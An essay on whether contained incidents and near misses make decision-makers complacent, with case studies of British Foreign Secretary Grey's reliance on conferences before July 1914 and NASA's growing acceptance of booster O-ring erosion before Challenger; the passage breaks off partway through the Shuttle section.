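# Do contained safety incidents make decision-makers complacent about catastrophic risk?

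## What the question means and why it is hard to answer

A contained incident is a dangerous event that somebody stopped, or that stopped by itself, before it caused catastrophic harm. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, a pressure relief valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant who worked on the crisis, recalls that the nuclear industry took comfort from the accident as evidence that the safeguards worked, since the public came to no harm despite many operator errors and heavy damage to the plant. He suspects that most safety professionals would instead call it a near miss, in which the plant was lucky, and search it for things to fix.

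After a contained incident, the people in charge have to decide what to learn from it. Governments do this when a diplomatic crisis ends in a settlement, space agencies when a damaged vehicle lands safely, and AI laboratories when a system does something dangerous and someone shuts it down in time. The worry is mostly about a series of such incidents, in which each good outcome may make decision-makers a little more confident, until one crisis ends badly. Whether people learn this way is an empirical question, and the history of famous disasters, though the most obvious place to look for an answer, is a poor one.

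### The terms

People use "near miss" loosely. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines it as an event in which chance played a role in averting failure. *A Note on Definitions* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) defines it as a sequence of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. The two definitions usually cover the same events, but they can differ when a reactor shuts itself down one step short of damage. The reactor came close to an accident, but if its shutdown system is reliable, chance had little to do with the outcome. The first definition is more useful for studying complacency, because people can reasonably expect a good outcome to happen again if it didn't depend on chance. This report therefore uses "near miss" to mean a contained incident in which chance played a part in the good outcome.

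A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a cross-industry workshop, describes precursors loosely as the building blocks of accidents. Three Mile Island had a precursor a year and a half earlier, when a relief valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the staff misread the signals for a while before they halted the sequence of events. Many precursors are much milder than that, and a near miss is a particularly severe precursor.

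A false alarm is an event that looked dangerous but could not have led to catastrophe. In practice, it can be hard to tell from a near miss. In October 2014, during the Ebola outbreak, airlines removed several passengers who had flu-like symptoms and some connection to Africa. All those tested by mid-month were negative, and experts called the incidents false alarms. Sandman pointed out at the time that the experts would change their minds in hindsight if a traveler from West Africa ever infected other passengers.

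People can interpret the same near miss as proof that the system withstands the danger ("it did not happen"), which is a resilient reading, or as proof that the system is exposed ("it almost happened"), which is a vulnerable reading. People interpreted Three Mile Island both ways.

Complacency means lowering one's estimate of a risk, or one's precautions against it, by more than the evidence warrants. The estimate and the precautions do not always change together. Sandman describes nurses who have breached infection-control rules many times without infecting anyone and now estimate the risk to be lower, because they have concluded that infection control is forgiving. A manager may still call a hazard grave but cut inspections because money is short and nothing has happened yet. A person can also keep worrying and keep working but trust one remedy too much. For example, a foreign minister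 who has settled two crises by calling a conference may take the third just as seriously but prepare nothing except another conference. A survey of risk beliefs would detect complacency in the nurses, but not in the manager or the minister.

### Four answers

The view that contained incidents make people complacent comes largely from research on decision-making. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organizations and managers count near misses as successes, so they fail to learn from them and feel safer than before. Sandman calls the result "learned overconfidence" and thinks the research shows unequivocally that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. In organizations, complacency can develop slowly and collectively, as staff come to accept a departure from their own safety standard because nothing bad has followed. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance.

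Safety engineers tend to give the opposite answer, that people learn caution from contained incidents. The National Academy of Engineering committee regarded near misses as a chance to learn what can go wrong without having an accident, and held that where accidents are rare, spreading information about precursors can reduce complacency. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, which deals with fields such as nuclear energy, aviation and defense, also treats near misses as early warnings. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* describes them as early signs of stress in the system. These sources claim that an organization can benefit from an incident if somebody reports it, analyzes it and acts on it. Dillon and Tinsley could accept all of that and still doubt that organizations usually do so.

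A third view is that contained incidents justify some reassurance, because an incident that stops short of disaster is some evidence that something keeps such incidents from becoming disasters. The National Academy of Engineering committee conceded this point, calling precursors without accidents "inherently ambiguous" because the precursor indicates risk while the absence of an accident indicates safety. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) recommends studying near misses in hospitals for the same two reasons, to find weaknesses in care and to learn how staff and systems recover from danger.

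Sandman gives the clearest account of why reasonable people disagree on this question. In his account, it depends on what they know about the escalation probability, the chance that an incident, once begun, becomes a catastrophe. A safety officer who already knows that probability learns from another near miss only that incidents are happening, perhaps more often than she thought, so she takes it as a warning. Workers who do not know the probability also learn something about it. If they have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times without an explosion, they have reason to think that tanks rarely explode, an inference Sandman calls natural and rational. The same report can therefore make the officer more worried and the crew less worried without either making a mistake. Sandman offers this as a hypothesis and says he had found no study that addressed it. It fits the difference between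 old technologies and new ones. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post on global risks, cites industrial research that found 50 to 100 near misses per crash, but nobody has such a ratio for a technology without a record of crashes.

The fourth answer is that the effect depends on how people interpret the incident. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people "illegitimately" underestimate later danger and take more risk when they interpret near misses as disasters that did not occur. Interpreting them as disasters that almost happened encourages people to take more precautions. Sandman's summary of this research is more pessimistic. He writes that people who see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability are about as likely to take precautions as people who never heard of one. If he is right,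 stressing how close a call was keeps people from becoming less cautious but does not make them more cautious. Deciding between the two accounts requires looking at the experiments themselves.

People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item scale that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience, and uses it to predict how people responded to a disaster scenario. These differences make the fourth answer, which reconciles the engineers with the decision researchers, more plausible. They also make it less useful, because it predicts little unless we know beforehand how a given minister or manager will interpret a near miss.

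### How a run of escapes can end badly without complacency

In a discussion among historians of the First World War on the Cambridge Blog (2014), the moderator began with the puzzle of why the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war but failed to do so in 1914. Either growing complacency or bad luck would explain the difference.

Suppose that every crisis has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of coming through five crises is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one disaster, even though nobody has grown careless and the fifth crisis was no more dangerous than the first. With seven crises, a disaster is slightly more likely than not (52%). On this constant-chance explanation, the run ends in disaster because the same risk was repeated. The idea has a long history in industrial safety. Engineers have assumed that only chance separates near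 accidents from accidents, and Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, traces that assumption to a 1931 textbook.

Under this explanation, the fifth crisis still carries a 10% risk after four escapes, so a disaster is never "due". Sandman warns of two opposite gambler's fallacies: safety professionals come to think a string of near misses means a disaster is overdue, and people come to expect the string to continue.

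A series of contained crises followed by a disaster is only weak evidence that complacency, rather than luck, explains the outcome. Suppose growing complacency raises the probability of escalation from 10% in the first crisis to 15%, 20%, 25% and finally 30% in the fifth. The chance of exactly four contained crises followed by a disaster is then about 14%, compared with about 7% if the probability stays at 10%. So even this exact sequence favors fairly steep growth in complacency over pure luck by only two to one. It equally favors any other explanation for the same increase in risk, including some unrelated to anyone's confidence, such as bigger armies or older equipment.

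A case supports the complacency claim only if there is evidence that the containment of earlier incidents led decision-makers to see the danger as smaller, drop a safeguard or rely more on a single remedy. Since some reassurance may be justified, the change must also go further than those outcomes warranted.

Some well-known cases fail this test. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake in similar conditions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew reported their escape and the company alerted all its pilots, as the caution answer predicts. The TWA crew never received the warning, because the airlines had no established way to share such reports. Similarly, the management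 at Davis-Besse documented the plant's stuck valve and learned from it but told nobody outside the plant, so the managers at Three Mile Island could not benefit.

Even a shared system can fail in this way. Tamuz reports that analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential national scheme that grew out of the TWA crash, noticed that skilled pilots flying at the prescribed distance behind Boeing 757s were almost losing control in the planes' wake. The information did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, which took no corrective action until several accidents had happened. A near miss cannot make people complacent if they never learn of it.

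### The escapes that nobody remembers

The other difficulty is selection, because investigators look for precursors after a serious accident and almost always find some. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes management researchers who spent seven years studying near misses in dozens of companies, at NASA and in laboratory simulations. They reported that multiple near misses had preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. That finding is not decisive unless we also know how often multiple near misses occur and no disaster follows.

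Sandman asks whether a tank that blew up yesterday had more near misses in earlier years than the tanks that did not blow up. In aviation, pilots or crew make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), a university press release. An investigator who finds such an error behind a crash has therefore found something that also happened on most flights that landed safely. Even if every crash followed an error of this kind, knowing that a flight had one would raise its chance of crashing by just under half. Severe near misses are rarer and presumably more informative, but they too need to be compared with uneventful cases. Hindsight makes the evidence harder to judge, because people who know that an accident happened tend to think that observers should have seen it coming.

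Successful reforms leave little evidence to study because the disasters they prevent never happen. At the National Academy of Engineering's workshop, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell compared cases in which managers ignored precursors and catastrophes followed with cases in which they heeded precursors and disasters "may have been avoided". No one can be sure that those disasters would otherwise have happened. If United's alert had reached other airlines in 1974, TWA 514 would probably have landed safely, and few people would now cite it or the United flight that prompted the alert.

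The record also omits organizations that grew careless but avoided disaster by luck, so the famous cases do not necessarily exaggerate complacency. If carelessness raises the chance of disaster, careless organizations will be overrepresented among disasters, but a collection of disasters cannot show how often carelessness or reform follows a contained incident.

Better evidence comes from starting with incidents and tracking what followed, whether or not it was an accident. In an industry with many firms and a long record, researchers can count incidents of a given kind and check whether accidents then became more or less frequent. They must pool data across firms because any one organization has too few accidents to learn much from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) made this problem well known.

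Incident counts are hard to interpret. Tamuz found that the number of voluntary reports changes with people's incentives to report, so a rise may mean that danger has increased or only that people are more willing to report it. Counts also depend on how incidents are defined. Air traffic controllers once left a near miss over La Guardia Airport unreported because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. Automated surveillance gives steadier counts but less information about why things went wrong.

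Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers randomly choose who hears about a near miss. Any later difference in risk-taking can therefore be attributed to hearing about it. But the stakes are usually imaginary, and participants decide in minutes instead of years.

For wars and other catastrophes that are too rare to study statistically, the best available evidence is what people wrote before they knew the outcome. Minutes, letters and budgets can show that an official relaxed after a near miss, and sometimes why, but not how many others stayed vigilant after a similar one.

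## The great-power crises before 1914

The historians on the Cambridge Blog wondered why the powers had managed earlier Balkan crises but failed in 1914. Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks more broadly why a general war did not come much earlier if the international system was so militarized. He points out that Europe's great powers had gone 44 years without fighting one another, the longest such peace until the end of the Cold War.

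In the decade before 1914, the great powers got through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and several during the Balkan Wars without going to war with each other. Sir Edward Grey, who became British Foreign Secretary in December 1905, dealt with nearly all of them and was still in office during the crisis of July 1914. His dispatches survive, along with the notes his officials wrote on incoming telegrams, so we can compare what he concluded from the earlier crises with what he did in the last one.

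### Morocco and Bosnia

In 1904 France recognized Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain in return recognized French predominance in Morocco. Germany challenged the agreement the next year. Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier and declared his support for Moroccan independence, and his government demanded an international conference. At the conference, held in Algeciras, Spain, in early 1906, only Austria-Hungary gave Germany much support, and France gained much of the influence it wanted. The crisis ended without war, but German pressure had pushed Britain and France closer together, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had allowed their general staffs to begin talks about fighting side by side.

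The next crisis began in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ottoman provinces it had occupied for thirty years. The Russian Foreign Minister, Alexander Izvolsky, had supported the annexation at first, apparently hoping it would lead to a European conference where Russia could also revise the rules on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The plan collapsed when the news came out too early and the British cabinet refused to concede on the straits. Serbia demanded compensation, and Russia backed it. The dispute lasted until March 1909, when Russia, unready for war, accepted the annexation under German pressure. Russian leaders and their friends in London remembered this as a humiliation, although Izvolsky had helped to bring it about.

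In 1911 French troops occupied the Moroccan capital, Fez, and Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir. Britain publicly supported France, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate in exchange for part of the French Congo. By then the change in Morocco had already started another conflict. France had promised Italy ten years earlier that Italy could have influence in Libya if anyone altered Morocco's status, and in September 1911 Italy invaded Ottoman-ruled Libya. Serbia and Bulgaria saw an opportunity while the Ottomans were fighting Italy, and they formed an alliance with Russian help in the spring of 1912. That October they went to war with the Ottoman Empire, along with Greece and Montenegro.

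France's gain in Morocco gave Italy a claim, and Italy's war then gave the Balkan states an opportunity. These links already cast doubt on the constant-chance explanation, which assumes that the crises were independent and equally likely to lead to war.

### The Balkan Wars and the London conference

The Balkan allies won quickly, and Serbia claimed a port on the Albanian coast of the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary had many South Slav subjects, saw a larger Serbia as a threat, and was willing to fight to keep Serbia from the sea. Sergei Sazonov, Izvolsky's successor as Russian Foreign Minister, took Serbia's side. Russia had no direct interest in the port, but Izvolsky, now ambassador in Paris, warned that giving it up would mean a "fresh humiliation of Russia." In mid-November 1912 Sir George Buchanan, the British ambassador in St. Petersburg, reported that Sazonov would rather settle matters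 "with the sword" than postpone an inevitable war.

Less than two weeks later, on November 25, Sazonov gave way and agreed to an alternative under which all Albanian ports would be neutral and the powers would guarantee their status. Two days later he backed away from it, then accepted it again the same day. An official at the Foreign Office called him "a sad wobbler." Officials in London did not know how close the decision had been inside Russia. The Tsar and his war minister wanted to mobilize part of the army that winter, until Vladimir Kokovtsov, the head of the Council of Ministers, talked them out of it. Austria-Hungary refused to yield on the port but did not attack, which gave Sazonov time to change his mind.

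The ambassadors of the powers first met under Grey in London on December 17, three weeks after Russia had conceded the main point. Grey had made that concession a condition of holding the conference. On November 19 he had thought a French proposal for a conference premature, and he agreed to informal talks only after the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, pressed for them two days later.

The conference sat until August 1913 and drew the borders of the new Albanian state. Its most dangerous dispute was over the town of Scutari, which the powers had assigned to Albania but Montenegro captured and refused to leave. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, had warned for months that there would be the gravest consequences if Austria acted alone. In April he decided that Scutari was not worth a war. Austria-Hungary threatened to use force, and the Montenegrins left at the last minute, on May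 4. Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, complained that Sazonov could have spared everyone considerable anxiety by saying so earlier. He wrote that in future Britain should find out "without ambiguity" what Sazonov's policy was before taking any action.

A third crisis followed in October 1913, after the conference had closed. Serbian troops had moved into territory that the powers had given to Albania. On October 18 Austria-Hungary, without waiting for the other powers, gave Serbia eight days to withdraw, and Serbia agreed within days. Grey accepted the result but disliked the method, which he thought amounted to breaking up the concert, the old custom by which the powers settled such disputes together.

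The crises over the port and over Scutari were true near misses, because their outcomes depended a good deal on chance. A different adviser to the Tsar, or a more stubborn king in Montenegro, could have changed the result.

### The lesson Grey drew

According to a fairly good explanation in the Foreign Office files, these crises had ended peacefully because Russia backed down or lost interest each time. Hugh O'Beirne, a diplomat at the British embassy in St. Petersburg, reported in late October 1913 that Russia was "little disposed to run the risk of war" for the Slav states. Buchanan and Nicolson had each written much the same about individual crises. Anyone who took this explanation seriously would have worried, because it meant that peace in Europe depended on a minister whom the British found unpredictable and did not control.

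Grey drew the more comforting lesson that a conference of ambassadors had kept the peace and could do so again. He wrote in his memoirs that by such means "we could keep the peace of Europe in any crisis." The Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, gave Grey's diplomacy most of the credit for preventing a war between the powers in the earlier crisis. He recalled that in 1914 the government set out to solve a new crisis in the same way, the "happy precedent still fresh in the memory."

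Memoirs are poor evidence on this point because both men wrote after the war, and Grey had a reason to defend the value of conferences, since he blamed Germany for refusing the one he proposed in 1914. But records from before the war support the same conclusion. In the week before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Grey and Lichnowsky agreed that the powers should continue their consultations if a new Balkan crisis arose. On July 9, Grey told Lichnowsky that he would continue the policy he had followed through the Balkan crisis, and would hold to it more closely if the risk of war grew. On July 25, he reminded Lichnowsky that the ambassadors' conferences had averted a world war.

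Some confidence in the conference was reasonable. It had kept six governments talking for eight months, helped them through the quarrel over Scutari, and given Russia a respectable way to confirm a retreat. But it had never persuaded a great power to abandon a demand it was ready to fight for. Grey knew that Russia had retreated first, because he had refused to convene the ambassadors until it gave way. The conference's success was therefore little evidence that such a meeting could make a great power back down.

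Grey also had reason to expect that the next crisis would be different. Kokovtsov lost his post at the end of January 1914. The British did not know what he had done in the winter of 1912, but O'Beirne had described him as a strong influence for peace at any price, and his dismissal worried Grey at the time. In March, Buchanan reported that the Tsar and most of his advisers favored a "firmer and more resolute attitude" than Russia had shown in the recent Balkan crisis. Other reports described a growing Russian army. The British ambassador in Vienna had warned as early as January 1913 that Austria-Hungary would settle its next dispute with Serbia alone, whatever the consequences.

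The disputes also differed in kind. In 1912 and 1913 the powers were dividing land that the Ottomans had lost, so Serbia could go without a port and still gain a great deal. In July 1914 either Austria-Hungary would humble Serbia or Russia would save it. There was less time, too. Grey thought a conference could start at a day's notice, although the first one had taken three weeks to arrange.

### Grey in July 1914

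On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb killed Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. For the next three and a half weeks Grey did little beyond urging moderation on ambassadors. Some historians argue that he did so little because poor intelligence, or the cabinet's preoccupation with Home Rule for Ireland, kept the British from seeing the danger until Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on July 23.

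This explanation doesn't fit what Grey said at the time. On July 6 Lichnowsky warned him that Vienna meant to humiliate Serbia in some way. By July 8 Grey was already anxious that the murder might lead to a general war. The historian Michael Ekstein set out the evidence for Grey's early alarm in a 1972 article, but later accounts have often overlooked it.

The warnings then became more specific. On July 9 Grey received a report that the Russian ambassador in Vienna expected any war against Serbia to become a general European war. A week later the British ambassador there, Maurice de Bunsen, wrote that Austria-Hungary would use force unless Serbia complied at once and without conditions. On July 18 news came from St. Petersburg that an Austrian ultimatum might lead Russia to take precautionary military measures. Yet Lichnowsky reported on July 20 that Grey was still optimistic about a peaceful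 solution. Grey was counting on Austria-Hungary to make reasonable demands and on Germany to keep those demands reasonable.

He did have a plan. He and Nicolson had agreed to hold the conference in reserve and propose it if the outlook worsened. But waiting made a settlement harder. In early July, Britain might have offered Austria-Hungary an international inquiry into the murder, with some promise of satisfaction from Serbia. After the ultimatum, the governments in Vienna and St. Petersburg had staked their prestige, and an offer that either could have accepted two weeks earlier would have looked like a defeat.

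Grey first raised the crisis with the cabinet on July 24. The next day he proposed that Britain, France, Germany and Italy mediate between Austria-Hungary and Russia, and then left for a weekend in the country. On July 26 the Foreign Office expanded the proposal into a full conference in London, on condition that all sides suspend "active military operations" while it met.

That condition allowed armies to mobilize as long as they stayed on their own side of the border. This mattered because Germany expected to fight on two fronts and its war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian preparation reduced Germany's advantage. Buchanan understood this, and on July 25 he warned Sazonov that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once. But on the same day Grey told the Russian ambassador in London that mobilization by Austria-Hungary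 and Russia was almost inevitable, and he suggested that mediation could follow it. When Lichnowsky raised reports of Russian preparations on July 26, Nicolson replied that the main thing was to prevent active operations.

Grey had a reason to accept Russia's mobilization that had little to do with faith in conferences. If the Russian threat made Germany restrain Austria-Hungary, the crisis would end. If Germany used the talks to stall, it would lose time that its war plan needed. In either case, Russia would be in a stronger position, and Britain would have avoided a quarrel with a friendly power.

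The conference never met. Germany and Austria-Hungary opposed it, Russia at first preferred direct talks, France hesitated, and several rival proposals were circulating. Meanwhile, Russia began preparatory military measures on July 25 and 26, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28.

On July 28, the Kaiser suggested a plan that might still have stopped the war from spreading. Austria-Hungary would occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and halt there until Serbia met its demands. Grey proposed much the same plan the next day without knowing of the Kaiser's. But on July 30, the Kaiser learned that Russia had been preparing for war for five days, and he angrily refused to mediate further.

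Grey made his boldest proposal on July 31. The four powers outside the quarrel would see that Austria-Hungary got full satisfaction from Serbia, provided Serbia kept its independence and territory, and all sides would suspend military operations and preparations. The proposal finally addressed both Austria-Hungary's distrust and the problem of mobilization, but by then Russia had ordered general mobilization and Germany was about to respond.

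### Other explanations of Grey's conduct

Several historians do not accept that overconfidence explains much of this. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), argues that Grey had conceded by July 8 that a European war was almost inevitable, and so did not try to prevent one. On this view, Grey cared most about his understanding with France and Russia and would not risk it by opposing Russia over Serbia. Much of the record supports Clark. Grey had followed the Russian line in every Balkan crisis since 1908, whatever he thought of the merits. In November 1912 the Foreign Office thought the Serbian port was a foolish reason for war, but it would not press Russia to drop the issue.

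That continuity weakens one part of the complacency case. If Grey had always deferred to Russia, we don't need new confidence to explain why he tolerated Russian mobilization in 1914. But his loyalty to the Entente explains less well why he didn't promote an inquiry or approach Vienna in the first three weeks of July, when he could have done either without breaking with anyone. Lichnowsky also reported on July 20 that Grey was optimistic, which would be odd if Grey had given up on peace. And on July 31 Grey told the German government that if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences.

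Thomas Otte, in *July Crisis* (2014), comes closer to defending Grey, arguing that he intervened early and showed real leadership but could not sway the governments on the continent. Whether Grey intervened early depends on what counts as intervention. He spoke to the German and Russian ambassadors in the first days of July, but he had urged moderation in the same way throughout the Balkan Wars, and he made no specific proposal until July 25.

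Annika Mombauer considers Grey peripheral because the important decisions were made in Vienna and Berlin. She also doubts that the British could have seen how this crisis differed from earlier ones, given the secrecy in those two capitals. That seems too generous to the British. They could not have known the exact terms of the ultimatum, but their own diplomats had reported the change in Russian policy and Vienna's impatience months before.

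Her first point is harder to answer. In early July Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary even at the risk of war with Russia. Historians in the tradition of Fritz Fischer, who held that Germany sought to dominate Europe, think that German leaders were prepared for a general war or wanted one. If they are right, a better British policy might have changed little. Luigi Albertini, whose three-volume history of the crisis remains a standard work, thought that some agreement on a halt in Belgrade would probably have emerged if Russia had waited longer before mobilizing. The disagreement is about whether Grey's error caused the war, and he could have been complacent in either case.

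Ekstein himself argued that Grey drew a different lesson from the successful handling of the Balkan Wars, which was to rely on a "peace party" in Berlin to hold Austria-Hungary back. Grey could easily have drawn both lessons, since a conference needed German cooperation to work. The Marquess of Crewe, a cabinet colleague, thought afterwards that the whole government had probably been "a little over-flattered by the success of the Balkan Conference."

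### What other governments learned

Leaders in other capitals mostly drew less reassuring lessons. After 1909 Russian leaders resolved not to back down in that way again, and their retreats in 1912 and 1913 strengthened that resolve. They had avoided war partly because the army was not ready. In 1911 the French and Russian chiefs of staff had agreed that Russia needed at least two more years before it could fight a general war, and many in the Russian government thought it should wait until about 1917. Each retreat was therefore partly a postponement, and was weak evidence of how Russia would behave with a stronger army.

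France's position changed as well. It had earlier shown no interest in fighting over a Balkan dispute, but in November 1912 it would not restrain Russia, partly because its generals had become more confident of winning. Russian diplomats were encouraged by what they called a completely new French view.

Austria-Hungary's leaders lost faith in conferences. The London conference had met their main demand by keeping Serbia off the Adriatic. But Russia then pushed to keep important market towns out of Albania, and Germany showed little interest in the details, so the Austrians felt isolated. When Serbia ignored the new border, a threat from Vienna achieved in days what months of joint diplomacy had not. The Kaiser was pleased that Austria-Hungary had "shown her teeth" and hoped that it would continue. After October 1913, ministers in Vienna had good reason to prefer an ultimatum to another conference,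 and they blamed their trouble on the conferences Grey favored.

Austria-Hungary's success in October 1913 may also have bred some complacency. It had threatened force twice in a year, and Russia had stayed out both times, so leaders in Vienna and Berlin had grounds to hope that Russia would stay out again. But they knew that it might not, and they went ahead anyway in July 1914. That looks more like a gamble by leaders who thought their position was worsening than a failure to notice the danger.

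Rearmament made the gamble more attractive. Germany enlarged its army in 1912, after the Agadir crisis, and by much more in 1913, after the first Balkan War. France lengthened military service from two years to three, and Russia adopted a large program due for completion in 1917. Frightened by the crises, these governments were taking precautions rather than growing complacent. But together the precautions gave German generals a reason to prefer war sooner rather than later, because Russia would be harder to beat by 1917. On July 16, 1914, Grey remarked that Germany was really frightened by Russia's growing strength and might bring on a conflict before Russia had finished its strategic railways.

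Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, approach the same problem by comparing the July Crisis with earlier crises. Conditions already present in 1912 cannot by themselves explain why war came two years later. This applies to many of the usual explanations, since the rival alliances, the arms race and the cult of the offensive among military planners were all in place when Sazonov gave up the Serbian port. The comparison therefore focuses on what had changed, above all in the Balkans. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory, and the Ottoman Empire had almost vanished from Europe. After Serbia and Bulgaria fought each other in 1913, Russia concentrated its support on Serbia, the more anti-Austrian of the two. To Austria-Hungary, another compromise now seemed likely to weaken it further.

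Levy and Mulligan also stress a second change, the loss of Franz Ferdinand himself. The archduke had little affection for Serbia, but he feared that attacking it would bring war with Russia, and he had used his influence against the generals who wanted to attack. His assassination gave Austria-Hungary a stronger grievance than in any earlier crisis and removed its most powerful advocate of peace. No government had planned that combination, and complacency did not cause it. It is the strongest evidence in the sequence of crises that bad luck contributed to the war.

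### Did people expect war?

If contained crises had made Europeans complacent in general, we would expect them to have thought war less and less likely. Many did think it unlikely. Holger Afflerbach has described the idea of the "improbable war" as common before 1914, and most of Europe greeted the assassination in Sarajevo with indifference. Investors seem to have been calm too. Niall Ferguson found that the government bond market did not react strongly to the danger until the last days of July, a month after the assassination.

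These observations establish that people were surprised, but not why. An investor could reasonably have expected another Balkan murder to pass as the earlier crises had, and still have lost money. To blame the earlier crises for the surprise, we would need to know that people who had followed them closely came to expect peace more strongly than the evidence justified, and we cannot infer that from a fall in bond prices in late July.

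Military History's *Book of the Month July Crisis*, a review of Otte's book, argues more broadly that no decision-maker wanted a European war, but that a long peace had deprived them of what Henry Kissinger called "the sense of the tragic." This may describe some of the diplomats, but it fits the soldiers badly, since the chiefs of staff of all the great powers had come to see war as imminent and inevitable. Izvolsky, too, had written in October 1912 that a decisive Balkan victory would mean preparing for a "great and decisive general European war." Confidence and fatalism coexisted, often in the same government.

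Better relations between rivals could also make a crisis more dangerous. Friedrich Kiessling has argued that détente, which governments pursued for stability, made allies afraid of being abandoned. When Germany worked with Britain during the Balkan Wars, Austria-Hungary had less reason to count on German support, and France and Russia could have similar doubts about Britain. By July 1914 each government felt a strong need to prove its loyalty, so the pressure to support allies was greatest just after a period of cooperation between rivals.

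### How far complacency explains 1914

The test from the opening section is whether earlier escapes made someone less careful than the evidence warranted, and Grey's conduct before July 23 meets it fairly well. He expected a conference to work because he thought the last one had worked, and he said so before he knew how the crisis would end. His own files contained a better explanation of the earlier outcomes and several reasons to expect a different one this time. He never stopped believing that war was possible, but he trusted conferences too much to prevent it. His acceptance of Russian mobilization is much weaker evidence, since loyalty to the Entente accounts for it and he had shown the same loyalty before any conference could have made him overconfident.

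Grey, however, was only one minister, and his government had the least direct part in the quarrel. The governments in Vienna, Berlin and St. Petersburg chose war largely out of resentment and fear of decline, and the earlier crises had intensified both. The escalation probability had risen, but mainly because each settlement left some government less willing to accept the next one. Someone who judged the danger in June 1914 by counting peaceful outcomes would have treated Russia's retreat in 1912 as another success, even though it gave the Russian government a reason to stand firm.

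## The Space Shuttle, where damage that did no harm became acceptable

Before every Space Shuttle launch, NASA's managers signed papers explaining why it was safe to fly with known faults. The papers were close to a record of how much risk the managers would accept, something foreign ministers before 1914 never had to write down about war. We can use the papers to follow the accepted risk from one flight to the next.

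The Shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing a crew. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. All seven people aboard died. The history of that joint comes mainly from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, which reproduces many of the engineers' memos and the managers' testimony.

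### The seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each of these "field joints", and putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the metal parts. The secondary ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring.

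In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal the wrong way and opened the gap it should have closed. The rings had to follow the moving metal within a fraction of a second, and the secondary ring could lose contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign. In a January 1979 memo for his branch chief, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable." Thiokol thought the gap opened less than Ray did, and the joint stayed as it was.

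Hot gas could damage a ring in two ways. In ordinary erosion, a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and burned away part of a ring that had already sealed. In blow-by, gas got past the ring before it sealed and eroded the rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described blow-by as a race between the ring sealing and the gas destroying it.

### How erosion became acceptable

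Inspectors first found O-ring erosion after the second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, deeper than in any other field joint that NASA recovered. Nobody raised the erosion in the reviews before the next flight.

A year later, after further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once pressure had built up. They reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning it had no reliable backup and its failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several of them told the Commission they had continued to believe the backup would nearly always work.

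NASA made the important decision after a flight in February 1984 on which gas eroded two primary rings. Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held pressure. On the basis of this margin of about 5%, NASA approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. Engineers had at first regarded any erosion as a design failure, but now they expected it up to a limit.

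Damage then became common, partly because of a safety test. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure, but the air then blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. The share of flights with damage in the booster's nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% after one pressure increase and to 88% after another. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it so that they could test the seals properly.

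In January 1985 a Shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings burned as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable." The analysis was 18 pages long at Marshall, but managers had cut it to a one-page chart that left out temperature by the time it reached the top-level review.

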